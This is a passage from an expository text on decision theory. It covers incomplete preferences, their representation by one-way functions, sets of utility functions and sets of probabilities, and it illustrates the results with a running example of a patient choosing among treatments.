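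Even the direct answers don't rule out that people have complete preferences but don't know what they are, since such people would also say "I don't know how I rank" the gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that "don't know" gambles had payoffs further from the reference gamble than "same" gambles did, which suggests that people found very different gambles hard to compare. But two gambles with very different payoffs can have almost equal utility, and someone who can only roughly calculate her own utilities would struggle to rank them.

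*Difficult Decisions*, an experiment on choices with unknown probabilities, comes closer to testing completeness itself. It sets limits on the choices that very general classes of complete preferences can explain, and treats choices outside those limits as evidence that the person can't rank the options. When subjects' choices didn't fit subjective expected utility, they usually didn't fit these wider classes either. Choices outside the limits also tended to occur with deliberate randomisation, so some people in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment may have let chance decide because they couldn't rank the urns.

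## Incomplete preferences over outcomes and lotteries: sets of utility functions

A patient who can't rank A and B violates P1, so Savage's theorem doesn't give her a utility function. Utilities can still describe her preferences, but in a different way. The simplest case involves only outcomes she could get for certain.

No single utility function can reproduce an incomplete ranking, because any two numbers can be compared. We can either accept a single function that matches the ranking only partly, or use several functions that together match it exactly.

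### One function that respects her preferences

A function u is a *one-way* or *Richter–Peleg* representation if u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, and u(x) = u(y) whenever the agent is indifferent between x and y. It may rank incomparable outcomes in any way.

We'll leave M aside for now and suppose that the patient ranks H above everything else, D below everything else, and A+ above A, but can't compare B with A or A+. A utility function that assigns H, A+, A, B and D the values 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 respects all her preferences. It still does if we change the value of B to 4.

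Such a function helps her choose. If an outcome has the highest value on a menu, nothing on the menu is better, so the outcome is maximal. But we can't recover her preferences from the values. A has a higher value than B in the first assignment, as it would if she preferred A. Equal values could mean either indifference or incomparability.

Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study how well one-way functions identify the maximal options in a menu. If a preorder has any one-way function, then for each menu it has one whose highest-valued options are exactly the maximal ones. For the patient's preferences, no single function does this for every menu. A+ and B are both maximal when they are the only options, so they would need equal values, and so would A and B for the same reason. A+ and A would then have equal values, although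 the patient prefers A+.

A one-way function always exists if the outcomes are countable. For larger sets, existence depends on *upper sets*. An upper set contains every outcome at least as good as one of its members. A preorder has a one-way function if and only if there is a sequence of upper sets such that, whenever x ≻ y, some set in the sequence contains x but not y. Given such a sequence, let u(x) be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the n-th set contains x. A better outcome belongs to every set that a worse one belongs to and to at least one more, so its value is higher. Conversely, if u is a one-way function, the sets {x : u(x) > q}, one for each rational number q, form such a sequence.

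Gorno and Monteiro trace this condition to work by Herden in 1989. Their own condition is closer to Debreu's, which used a countable set of outcomes to separate better options from worse ones. They instead use countably many groups of outcomes. The groups are disjoint and consistently ordered, and none contains a strictly ranked pair. A group separates x from y if x is at least as good as some member and y is not better than any member. A preorder has a one-way function exactly when such groups separate every strictly ranked pair, possibly after adding imaginary outcomes. For complete preferences, this reduces to Debreu's condition. They also extend the result to relations that aren't transitive, provided no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

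The lexicographic ranking of length and quality of life is complete, so a one-way function for it would be an ordinary utility function, and it has none. Some natural incomplete rankings also lack a one-way function. Suppose we compare infinite sequences of generations, each with a welfare level between 0 and 1. We count one sequence as at least as good as another if we can rearrange finitely many of its generations so that each generation has at least as much welfare as the corresponding generation in the other. Gorno and Monteiro explain that a 2003 theorem by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra amounts to the claim that this ranking has no one-way function.

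### A set of functions that reproduces them exactly

A *multi-utility representation* is a set of utility functions such that x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y.

Every preorder has such a representation, as Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, showed. We can build one from upper sets. For each outcome z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. The patient's five outcomes give five functions:

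| Function | H | A+ | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as H? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least as good as A+? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least as good as A? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least as good as B? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least as good as D? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third function ranks A above B and the fourth ranks B above A, so A and B are incomparable. Every function assigns A+ at least as high a value as A, and the second assigns A+ a strictly higher value, so A+ is better than A.

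The construction works for any preorder. If x ≽ y, then x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so no function gives x a lower value than y. Conversely, if no function gives x a lower value than y, then u_y must give x the value 1, because it gives y the value 1. This means x ≽ y.

The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity, so the existence of a multi-utility representation implies nothing more about the agent's preferences. Even the lexicographic ranking has one, although it needs uncountably many functions. We can turn any countable set of functions v₁, v₂, … that represents a preorder into a one-way function by rescaling each to take values between 0 and 1, then adding up vₙ/2ⁿ. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) improves on this by showing that we can choose a one-way function that gives equal values only to tied outcomes. Equal values then imply indifference, but a higher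 value can still mean either preference or incomparability.

A function in a multi-utility representation may give two outcomes the same value even when one is strictly better, as the first function in the table does with A+ and A. If the preorder has a one-way function w, we can fix this by replacing each function u with the functions u + εw for every positive ε. Each new function gives better outcomes strictly higher values. The new set still represents the same preferences, because if u(x) + εw(x) ≥ u(y) + εw(y) for every positive ε, then letting ε shrink to zero gives u(x) ≥ u(y). Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use the same method for lotteries. But the method requires a one-way function, and *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) notes that some preorders have no representation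 consisting only of one-way functions.

### A patient with two utility functions

A more informative theory has to include risk. Suppose the patient weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under both of these functions:

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 |
| A+ | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| M | 0.65 | 0.65 |
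| D | 0 | 0 |

The first function favours a longer life and the second a better one. There are 15 pairs of outcomes. H is better than each of the others, and each of the others is better than D, which settles nine pairs. A+ is better than A under both functions. The functions disagree about the remaining five pairs:

- A and B
- A+ and B
- A and M
- A+ and M
- B and M

So A, B and M are all incomparable. But an even chance of A or B has an expected utility of 0.7 under both functions, and M has only 0.65. The patient therefore prefers the even chance to M, although she prefers neither A nor B to M. This is possible because one function gives A a high value and B a low one, the other does the reverse, and the even chance averages the two values. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference is reasonable.

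A and B needn't be equally likely. If A has probability t and B has probability 1 − t, the lottery's expected utility is 0.6 + 0.2t under u₁ and 0.8 − 0.2t under u₂. Both are at least 0.65 when t is between 25% and 75%. Suppose her doctors know that 60% of patients like her have type 1. The drug, which gives A for type 1 and B for type 2, then has an expected utility of 0.72 under u₁ and 0.68 under u₂, while surgery has 0.6 under both. She therefore prefers the drug to standard care, which gives M, and standard care to surgery, even though she can't rank most of the treatments' possible results.

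We can avoid the patient's preference for the mixture by assigning each lottery an interval of utilities, as in a theory by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti that Evren (2012) discusses in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*. One of the theory's axioms implies that if three lotteries are all incomparable with one another, an even mixture of two of them can't be better than the third. But the theory typically violates independence, because a preference for p over q disappears when we mix both with enough of a third lottery.

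Incompleteness also changes how we measure utility. For Savage's agent, there is exactly one probability of H at which a bet that yields H, or otherwise D, is as good as A. This patient prefers A to the bet if the probability of H is at most 60%, and prefers the bet if it is at least 80%. In between, she can't compare them.

### From one-way expected utility to sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that without completeness we would get a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never published the details. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory based on a single function instead. His theorem covers lotteries over finitely many outcomes. It assumes that preferences form a preorder and meet two conditions:

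- **Independence**, in a two-way form. p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **A weak continuity condition.** If every mixture of p and q that contains some p is better than r, then r is not better than q.

There is then a utility function u such that p has higher expected utility than q whenever she prefers p to q (p ≻ q), and the two have equal expected utility whenever she is indifferent between them. The converses need not hold.

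For the patient with two utilities, the average of u₁ and u₂ is such a function. It gives A and B the value 0.7, A+ the value 0.72 and M the value 0.65. If she maximises it, she will never choose a lottery when a better one is available. But the average ranks A above M and ties A with B, so someone who saw only the average would infer preferences she doesn't have.

Aumann also claimed that if the menu is a convex polyhedron of lotteries (all the mixtures of some finite list), every maximal lottery on it maximises the expected value of some one-way utility. Aumann (1964) reported, in a correction also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that this claim was false as stated. It is true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do for our patient, or if the continuity condition is stronger.

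The claim also depends on the menu including mixtures. If the patient can choose only A, B or M for certain, M is maximal, but no one-way expected utility ranks M highest. Any such utility ranks the even chance of A or B above M, so it also ranks at least one of A and B above M.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out the many-dimensional idea. They assume that the outcomes form a *compact* metric space, such as any finite set, or all lifespans from 0 to 120 years. Preferences form a preorder and satisfy two axioms:

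- **Independence.** If p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for every r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a set of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set. The theorem closely resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it drops completeness and uses a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

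The set can be very large. Suppose a patient prefers a longer life to a shorter one but has no view about how much each extra year is worth. Her set contains every continuous utility function that never decreases with lifespan. She weakly prefers one treatment to another exactly when, for every age, it gives her at least as high a chance of living past that age. This is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. If treatment 1 gives a 90% chance of surviving five years and a 60% chance of surviving ten, and treatment 2 gives 80% and 50%, she prefers treatment 1 as long as its chances are no lower for any other number of years. If treatment 3 gives 70% and 65%, she can't compare it with treatment 1.

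### Why the set exists

The proof turns preferences into a geometrical shape. We can see the shape in the patient's case if we consider only lotteries over A, B and M. Moving from lottery q to lottery p changes the probability of A by some amount a and the probability of B by some amount b, so the probability of M changes by −(a + b). The move changes her expected utility under u₁ by

0.8a + 0.6b − 0.65(a + b) = 0.15a − 0.05b,

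and under u₂ by 0.15b − 0.05a. She weakly prefers p to q if neither number is negative, which means that b ≤ 3a and a ≤ 3b.

If we plot a and b on a plane, the moves she approves of fill a wedge between two lines through the origin. Replacing M with an even chance of A or B is the point (½, ½), which lies inside the wedge. Replacing M with A is the point (1, 0), and replacing A with M is the point (−1, 0). Both lie outside the wedge, so A and M are incomparable.

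If her preferences were complete, then for every move, the wedge would contain that move or its opposite. The wedge would then widen to a half-plane with a single boundary line, or to the whole plane if she were indifferent between everything, and one utility function would be enough to represent her preferences.

For the theorem, we know only the preferences and have to find the utilities. A 2002 draft signed "Manolo Sr." sets out the full argument, which first shows that we can cancel a shared part of two mixtures. Suppose the patient weakly prefers an even mixture of p and r to an even mixture of q and r. Applying independence twice shows that she still weakly prefers the first mixture when the share of p in it, and of q in the second, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Repeating this raises the share to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on. The share approaches 1, so by continuity she weakly prefers p to q.

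It follows that whether she weakly prefers p to q depends only on the direction of the move from q to p. Suppose r ≽ s and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Then p + λs = q + λr. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ turns them into lotteries, so a mixture of p and s is the same lottery as a mixture of q and r in the same proportion. Since r ≽ s, independence implies that she weakly prefers the mixture of q and r to the same mixture with s in place of r. She therefore weakly prefers the mixture of p and s to the mixture of q and s, and cancelling s gives p ≽ q.

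The approved moves therefore form a *cone*, meaning that stretching or shrinking an approved move gives another approved move. The cone is also convex. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then by independence an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as an even mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. Continuity and the compactness of the set of outcomes make the cone closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

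If a point lies outside a closed convex cone, then by a standard theorem of geometry some flat surface through the origin has the cone on one side and the point strictly on the other. In the plane this surface is a line. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function, because a linear function of changes in probability is a change in expected utility. So whenever the patient does *not* weakly prefer p to q, some utility function agrees with all her weak preferences but gives p a lower expected utility than q. Together, these functions represent her preferences exactly.

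With three outcomes, at most three functions are needed, because the cone lies in a plane and has only straight edges. With four outcomes, the cone lies in three-dimensional space and can be round, in which case describing it takes infinitely many functions.

### What is unique

Different sets of utilities can represent the same preferences. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the patient's set doesn't change the preferences, because a lottery that is at least as good as another under both functions is also at least as good under their average. Multiplying u₁ by 10 or adding 5 to u₂ doesn't change them either.

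Dubra and colleagues prove that these are essentially the only differences. Any set U that represents the preferences generates a closed convex cone, which consists of all sums of nonnegative multiples of functions in U, plus any constant, and all limits of such sums. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same cone. If U contains only one function, the cone consists of nonnegative multiples of that function plus constants, which gives the usual uniqueness up to a choice of zero and unit.

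We therefore can't tell from the patient's preferences whether she is torn between two ways of valuing life or among all the compromises between them. Her preferences determine only the two extremes, u₁ and u₂.

The same mathematics describes a group that prefers one option to another only when its members agree. Kurata and Nakamura consider groups whose members may be undecided, so each member has a set of utility functions. The usual Pareto principle says that society should weakly prefer an option if every member does. This lets a social planner ignore a utility function that every member finds plausible. Kurata and Nakamura show that the planner can't do this if society must also have no weak preference for an option when no member has one, provided that all the members' utility functions strictly rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way.

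### When there are too many outcomes

Compactness helps ensure that the cone is closed. The 2002 draft left open whether the theorem holds for some common outcome spaces that aren't compact, such as lifespans with no upper limit.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, ask how far the result extends to anything that can be mixed. They use the two-way form of independence and *mixture continuity*, which requires that q ≽ r whenever every mixture of p and q that contains some p is better than r. Aumann's condition required only that r not be better than q in that case. Any preferences represented by a set of expected utilities must satisfy mixture continuity.

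Whether mixture continuity is enough depends on the number of dimensions. If the outcomes are countable and each lottery has finitely many of them, mixture continuity guarantees a set of utility functions. But in every space with uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy both conditions and have no such set. McCarthy and colleagues restore the result by adding a condition that limits how complicated the preferences can be. This difficulty never arises for patients choosing among a few treatments.

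### Why continuity can force completeness

Continuity looks like a technical assumption, but without completeness it needs care. There are two natural ways to say that preferences don't jump:

- **Closed weak preference.** If p is the limit of lotteries that are all at least as good as q, then p is at least as good as q. The same holds for limits of lotteries that are all at most as good as q.
- **Open strict preference.** If p is better than q, then every lottery close enough to p is also better than q, and p is also better than every lottery close enough to q.

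These two conditions are equivalent if preferences are complete, because p is then better than q exactly when q is not at least as good as p. But they conflict for incomplete preferences. The economist David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that a preorder satisfying both must be complete if the agent strictly prefers some option to another and the options form a *connected* space, one that doesn't split into separate pieces. In 2011 Juan Dubra proved a version for lotteries that assumes independence and applies the two conditions only to mixtures.

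The reason is easy to see when there is a best outcome H and a worst outcome D. Compare any lottery q with bets that give H with probability t and D otherwise. The bet is at least as good as q when t is 1. Since weak preference is closed, there is a smallest t for which the bet is at least as good as q.

Suppose this smallest t is above zero. If the bet were strictly better than q, then by open strict preference we could lower t slightly and the bet would still be better, so t wouldn't be the smallest. The bet is therefore tied with q. If the smallest t is zero, D is at least as good as q, and since D is the worst outcome, the two are tied. So every lottery is tied with some bet on H. By independence, the agent ranks these bets by their chance of H, so she can compare any two lotteries.

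This argument doesn't apply to the patient with two utilities because her strict preferences aren't open. She strictly prefers an 80% chance of H to A, since the two are equal under u₁ and the bet is better under u₂, but she can't compare a 79.9% chance of H with A. She also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which is about strict preference. The 80% bet is better than A, and A is better than D, yet no mixture of the bet and D is better than A.

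Giving up independence wouldn't avoid the conflict. In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) show that two continuity conditions like Dubra's imply completeness even without independence. Under these conditions, a weak form of transitivity also implies full transitivity. They describe both continuity conditions as impossible to falsify by observation, even in principle. If that is right, experiments in which people say they can't rank two gambles are indirect evidence against the pair of conditions, but no experiment could show directly which one fails.

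Theorists who want to allow incompleteness therefore have three main options.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok choose to keep weak preference closed. The patient then prefers the 80% chance of H to A because the bet has higher expected utility under one utility function and lower under none. A drawback is that the two options tie under u₁, so if she maximises u₁ alone she might pick A, although she prefers the bet.

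Evren keeps strict preference open by representing it with a compact set of utilities, where p is better than q only if *every* function gives p a strictly higher expected utility. The patient then can't compare the 80% bet with A, and prefers the bet only once its chance of H exceeds 80%. In return, maximising any single function in the set always gives a maximal lottery. If the set is convex, every maximal lottery on a convex menu also maximises at least one of the functions. Evren mainly wants a theory that is easier to apply, and his version clearly is. But for the 80% bet, the closed version seems to describe the patient better, since her values give her no reason to prefer A.

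We can also **give up both continuity conditions**. If there are finitely many outcomes and the two-way form of independence holds, a set of *lexicographic* utilities still represents the preferences. Each member of this set is a list of utility functions, in which later functions matter only when the earlier ones tie. For example, a patient might first compare treatments by the chance of survival, and use u₁ and u₂ only when those chances are equal. Like the earlier patient who violated P6, she prefers H to M but prefers M to any lottery with a chance of death. Her preferences violate both continuity conditions. This option suits people who refuse to accept any risk of death for a better life, but it is unnecessary for someone who just finds A and B hard to compare.

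## Incomplete beliefs and incomplete values together

The patient with two utility functions knew the probability of each type because her doctors had told her. Without that information, a patient may be undecided about the probabilities, the value of the outcomes, or both.

### Acts that lead to lotteries

Most theorems about such patients use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. An *Anscombe–Aumann act* assigns a lottery, rather than a single outcome, to each state. For example, a treatment might give a 70% chance of H and a 30% chance of D for type 1, and M for certain for type 2. The chances within each lottery are known, but the probabilities of the types must still come from the patient's preferences.

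We can mix two such acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. An even mixture of surgery and the drug gives H or A with equal chances for type 1, and D or B with equal chances for type 2. Savage has to construct mixtures from events, which takes infinitely many states, but here two states are enough. If preferences form a preorder and satisfy continuity and the two-way form of independence, then whether the patient weakly prefers f to g depends only on the direction of the difference f − g, as it did for lotteries. P2 follows because anything two acts share cancels when we subtract one from the other.

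The geometrical argument from the last section gives a set of functions. Each function v assigns a number v(s, x) to every outcome x in every state s, and the value of an act under v is the sum of these numbers, weighted by the act's known chances. The patient weakly prefers f to g exactly when every function in the set gives f at least as high a value as g. Nau proves this for finitely many states and outcomes, assuming that one outcome is best, another is worst, and the best is strictly better than the worst.

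The number v(s, x) combines the probability of the state with the utility of the outcome. If it equals p(s)u(x), with the same utility function u in every state, then v is a *probability/utility pair*. When the patient's preferences are complete, she has only one function v, and Anscombe and Aumann ensure that it is such a pair with an axiom much like P3, called *state independence*. Under this axiom, if she weakly prefers one lottery to another given some event, and finds that event at least as likely as some positive known chance, she must have the same weak preference given any other event.

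### Incomplete beliefs

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a model with one utility function and a set of probability measures. The agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every measure in the set. Economists often call this model *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty from measurable risk.

Suppose the patient's probabilities for type 1 range from 0.3 to 0.6, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she has type 1. For such small stakes we can treat utility as proportional to money, so the ticket's expected value ranges from $30 to $60. She prefers the ticket to any sure amount up to $30, and prefers any sure amount of $60 or more to the ticket. She can't compare the ticket with amounts in between. A ticket that pays $100 for type 2 is worth between $40 and $70 to her, so she can't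 rank the two tickets either, although together they are worth exactly $100 to her.

If there are more than two types, a range for each type doesn't fully describe her beliefs. A patient might think types 1 and 2 are equally probable, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and that type 3 accounts for the rest. She is indifferent between a ticket on type 1 and a ticket on type 2, because their expected values are equal under every measure in her set. Another patient with the same ranges, but no view about how the first two types compare, can't rank these tickets.

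Bewley's agent can make the Ellsberg choices without violating P2. If her probability for a black ball ranges from 0 to 2/3, she can't compare a bet on red with a bet on black, or a bet on "black or yellow" with a bet on "red or yellow". Her choices therefore don't reveal preferences that could conflict. Cettolin and Riedl designed their urn experiment to look for the kind of preferences Bewley describes.

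The model is mathematically simple because it assumes that the patient can rank all lotteries. If A is exactly as good as a 70% chance of H, then by state independence the same is true given each type. Every function in her set therefore gives A a utility of 0.7 for both types, so these functions are all probability/utility pairs that differ only in their probabilities.

Her preferences determine her utility function up to a choice of zero and unit. They also determine her set of probabilities, if we include all averages and limits of its members. As with sets of utilities, adding averages doesn't change the preferences, so a patient who considers only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 has the same preferences as one who also considers every probability in between.

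### Incomplete values

The opposite case has one probability measure and a set of utility functions. To derive the probability from preferences, we need the patient to rank all bets between H and D. We can then find the known chance of H that she considers exactly as good as a bet on type 1. But state independence no longer ensures that her functions are probability/utility pairs.

Suppose the only outcomes are H, D and A, and a patient finds the two types equally probable. Given either type, she finds A at least as good as a 20% chance of H, and an 80% chance of H at least as good as A. She can't compare A with any chance in between. These limits are the same for both types, so she satisfies state independence. However, her set may include a function that gives A a utility of 0.2 for type 1 and 0.8 for type 2, and another with these utilities reversed. She then can't compare a treatment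 that gives A for type 1 and D for type 2 with one that gives D for type 1 and A for type 2. If H replaced A, she would be indifferent between them. State independence allows this combination, which Savage's P4 excludes.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) gives axioms for the model with one probability and many utilities. In that model, every act is exactly as good as the lottery it induces, so both treatments above are equivalent to an even chance of A or D. The patient's bets between H and D determine the probability, and her preferences among lotteries determine the set of utilities as uniquely as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem.

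Ok and his co-authors call the two kinds of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". They also show that preferences satisfying independence and continuity fit one of the two models exactly when they satisfy a partial form of completeness. Such preferences allow indecisiveness in beliefs or in tastes, but not both.

### Why averages cause trouble

Suppose a patient is torn between two views that differ in both probabilities and utilities. On the first, type 1 has probability 0.2 and A has utility 0.2. On the second, both numbers are 0.8. H has utility 1 and D has utility 0 on both views. She weakly prefers one treatment to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on both views.

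The average of the two views agrees with all her preferences, just as the average of two utility functions did. To find it, we average the products of probability and utility. For type 1, the product for A is 0.04 on the first view and 0.64 on the second, which gives 0.34. The average probability of type 1 is 0.5, so A has a utility of 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 there. For type 2 the product is 0.16 on both views, and the utility is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. The average therefore isn't a probability/utility pair. Other weights have the same effect:

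| Weight on the second view | Probability of type 1 | Utility of A for type 1 | Utility of A for type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the weight is w, setting the last two columns equal gives w² = w. So w must be 0 or 1, which means that only the two original views are pairs.

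Averaging the probabilities and the utilities separately gives 0.5 for both, but this pair contradicts some of her preferences. A treatment that gives D for type 1 and A for type 2 is worth 0.16 on both views, so she prefers a 20% chance of H to the treatment. Under the new pair, the treatment is worth 0.25 and ranks above that chance.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, describe a general version of this result, which they had proved in 1989. Suppose two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. Then only their own two probability/utility pairs respect all the strict preferences they share. For example, two doctors who disagree about both the diagnosis and the value of each outcome can decide jointly as a single expected-utility maximiser only if they adopt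 one doctor's probabilities and utilities or override a preference they share.

The set of agreeing probability/utility pairs may thus consist of two isolated points, whereas the geometrical argument produces a convex set, which also contains every average of the two. Each pair is a product of one function of the state and one function of the outcome, and an average of two such products usually isn't a product. Similarly, height and income might be independent within each of two countries but correlated in their combined population.

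Some analysts assess a set of probabilities and a set of utilities separately, then allow every combination. For the patient with two views, this adds one pair with probability 0.2 and utility 0.8, and another with probability 0.8 and utility 0.2. The treatment worth 0.16 on both of her views is worth 0.64 under the first new pair, so she no longer prefers the 20% chance of H to it. Nau finds no compelling axioms for this approach, though he notes that it arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities independently.

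### Utilities that are almost state-independent

Seidenfeld and his co-authors begin with strict preference, which they assume to be transitive and irreflexive (no act is better than itself). They also assume independence and a continuity condition. The continuity condition applies when two sequences of acts converge and each act in the first is better than the corresponding act in the second. Any act better than the first limit must then be better than the second, and any act worse than the second limit must be worse than the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition would be too strong, because it excludes a patient who ranks A between D and H but can't compare A with any lottery that gives both D and H a positive chance.

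These assumptions yield a convex set of utility functions over acts, in which utilities may depend on the state. Because averaging probability-utility pairs causes problems, the proof extends the preferences one step at a time instead of relying on convexity. It takes an outcome such as A, finds the range of chances of H that could be exactly as good as A, picks one, and adds this tie to the preferences. It repeats this for further acts until the ranking is complete. Different choices lead to different utility functions. Several sets of functions can represent the same preferences, so the theorem uses the largest. The theorem covers countably many outcomes, though for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes some of the functions may turn a strict preference into a tie.

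Two further axioms about state independence do not quite narrow the set to probability/utility pairs. Suppose the patient with two views also strictly prefers A to a 20% chance of H, and strictly prefers an 80% chance of H to A. The first preference excludes the first view, on which A is worth exactly 0.2, and the second excludes the other view. All the averages of the two views remain, but none of them is a probability/utility pair.

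Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore settle for utilities that are *almost state-independent*. For any tolerance, some agreeing function gives each lottery nearly the same utility in all states, except for states with a very small total probability. In the example, an average with a weight of 0.001 on the second view gives A a utility of about 0.202 for type 1 and 0.200 for type 2.

Nau takes weak preference as basic, so he can express the first of these strict preferences only with a margin, for example by saying that A is at least as good as a 20.1% chance of H. By state independence, the same preference must hold given type 2, which excludes the averages closest to the first view. The remaining averages all give A an overall utility above 0.201, so we can apply state independence again with a higher number. Repeating this eliminates every average and leaves only the second view. If the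 patient also adds a margin at the other end, her preferences become contradictory. A patient torn between exactly two views is therefore in an unstable position, since even a small margin at one end commits her to the view at the other.

### Stronger forms of state independence

Nau shows that with ordinary state independence, the set must contain at least one probability/utility pair. In his proof, he takes the highest chance of H that A is known to be at least as good as, and treats A as exactly as good as that chance in every state. He shows that this never creates a contradiction, then repeats the step for each remaining outcome. For the patient with equally probable types, this gives a pair in which A has utility 0.2.

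One agreeing pair isn't enough to reproduce her preferences, since other functions in the set may not be pairs. In Nau's example with three types, every agreeing pair gives a certain treatment an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the axioms guarantee only 0.5. He therefore proposes a stronger axiom. Suppose a weak preference between two acts still holds after we mix one lottery into the better act and another into the worse one, both conditional on the same event. The preference must then also hold if we mix in the same two lotteries conditional on a different event, using a smaller share of them if that event might be more probable than the first.

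We can apply this to the patient with equally probable types. Given type 1, she weakly prefers an 80% chance of H to A. We mix the 80% chance of H equally with "A for type 1", and A equally with "an 80% chance of H for type 1", with D for type 2 throughout. The two mixtures are identical, so the weak preference still holds. By Nau's axiom, it must also hold if the added lotteries apply to type 2 instead. The 80% chances of H on the two sides are then equally good, because the types are equally probable, so we can cancel them and conclude that "A for type 2" is at least as good as "A for type 1". The same argument with the types exchanged gives the reverse, so she must be indifferent between the two.

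With this axiom, the patient weakly prefers one act to another exactly when every agreeing pair gives the first act at least as high an expected utility. Her preferences determine the convex set that these pairs generate, but not which pair, if any, is her own. If we know only a finite list of her preferences, we can find all the functions v that agree with the list, keep those that are pairs, and use only these to compare treatments. If none are left, the listed preferences are inconsistent with the axioms.

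In 2015 Gil Riella proved a similar theorem, also for weak preference and finitely many outcomes, with a choice of conditions in place of Nau's. Under one of them, f is at least as good as g if every lottery f might lead to would be at least as good as g were the patient certain to get that lottery. This resembles half of Savage's P7. For complete preferences and finitely many states it adds nothing to monotonicity, because f is then at least as good as its worst lottery. If preferences are incomplete, f may have no worst lottery.

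The patient with equally probable types shows the difference it makes. She considers two treatments, in which D is the result whenever H isn't:

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | A | 50% chance of H |
| g | 20% chance of H | A |

Getting A for both types is at least as good as g, because it matches g for type 2 and is at least as good as a 20% chance of H for type 1. Getting a 50% chance of H for both types is also at least as good as g, because it gains 0.3 for type 1 and loses at most 0.3 for type 2. Riella's condition then requires her to weakly prefer f to g. But if A has a utility of 0.2 for type 1 and 0.8 for type 2, f is worth 0.35 and g is worth 0.5. If A has the same utility for both types, f is better by 0.15, whatever that utility is.

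Teddy Seidenfeld suggested to Nau keeping ordinary state independence and reasoning indirectly instead. Suppose the patient weakly preferred g to f. Every function in her set would then value A at least 0.3 higher for type 2 than for type 1. Since A is worth at least 0.2 for type 1, it would be worth at least 0.5 for type 2. By state independence, it would be worth at least 0.5 for type 1 too, and so at least 0.8 for type 2. Repeating the argument makes A worth at least 1.1, which is more than H. Weakly preferring g is therefore inconsistent, so on Seidenfeld's proposal she must prefer f.

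Nau replies that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference either way, so ruling out one preference doesn't establish the opposite one. He accepts that indirect reasoning could be a useful axiom, but objects that we can't test it separately from the other axioms. Riella's condition gives the same answer here, and a patient can judge whether she accepts it. That seems a better reason to prefer f than the fact that preferring g would lead to a contradiction.

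In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) start from strict preference and give two sets of axioms for representing preferences by probability/utility pairs. They also give new axioms for Bewley's model and for sets of utilities. Such representations help us say which of two patients is more undecided. Karni and Vierø define separate measures for the incompleteness of beliefs and tastes.

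### Gambles instead of preferences

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) connects these theorems with the theory of imprecise probability, which starts from the gambles a person would accept. Suppose the patient strictly prefers f to g. We subtract g's table of chances from f's and delete the column for the worst outcome, D. The deletion loses no information, because each row of the difference adds up to zero. The remaining numbers are gains and losses for each combination of type and outcome, and we can treat them as a gamble that she accepts.

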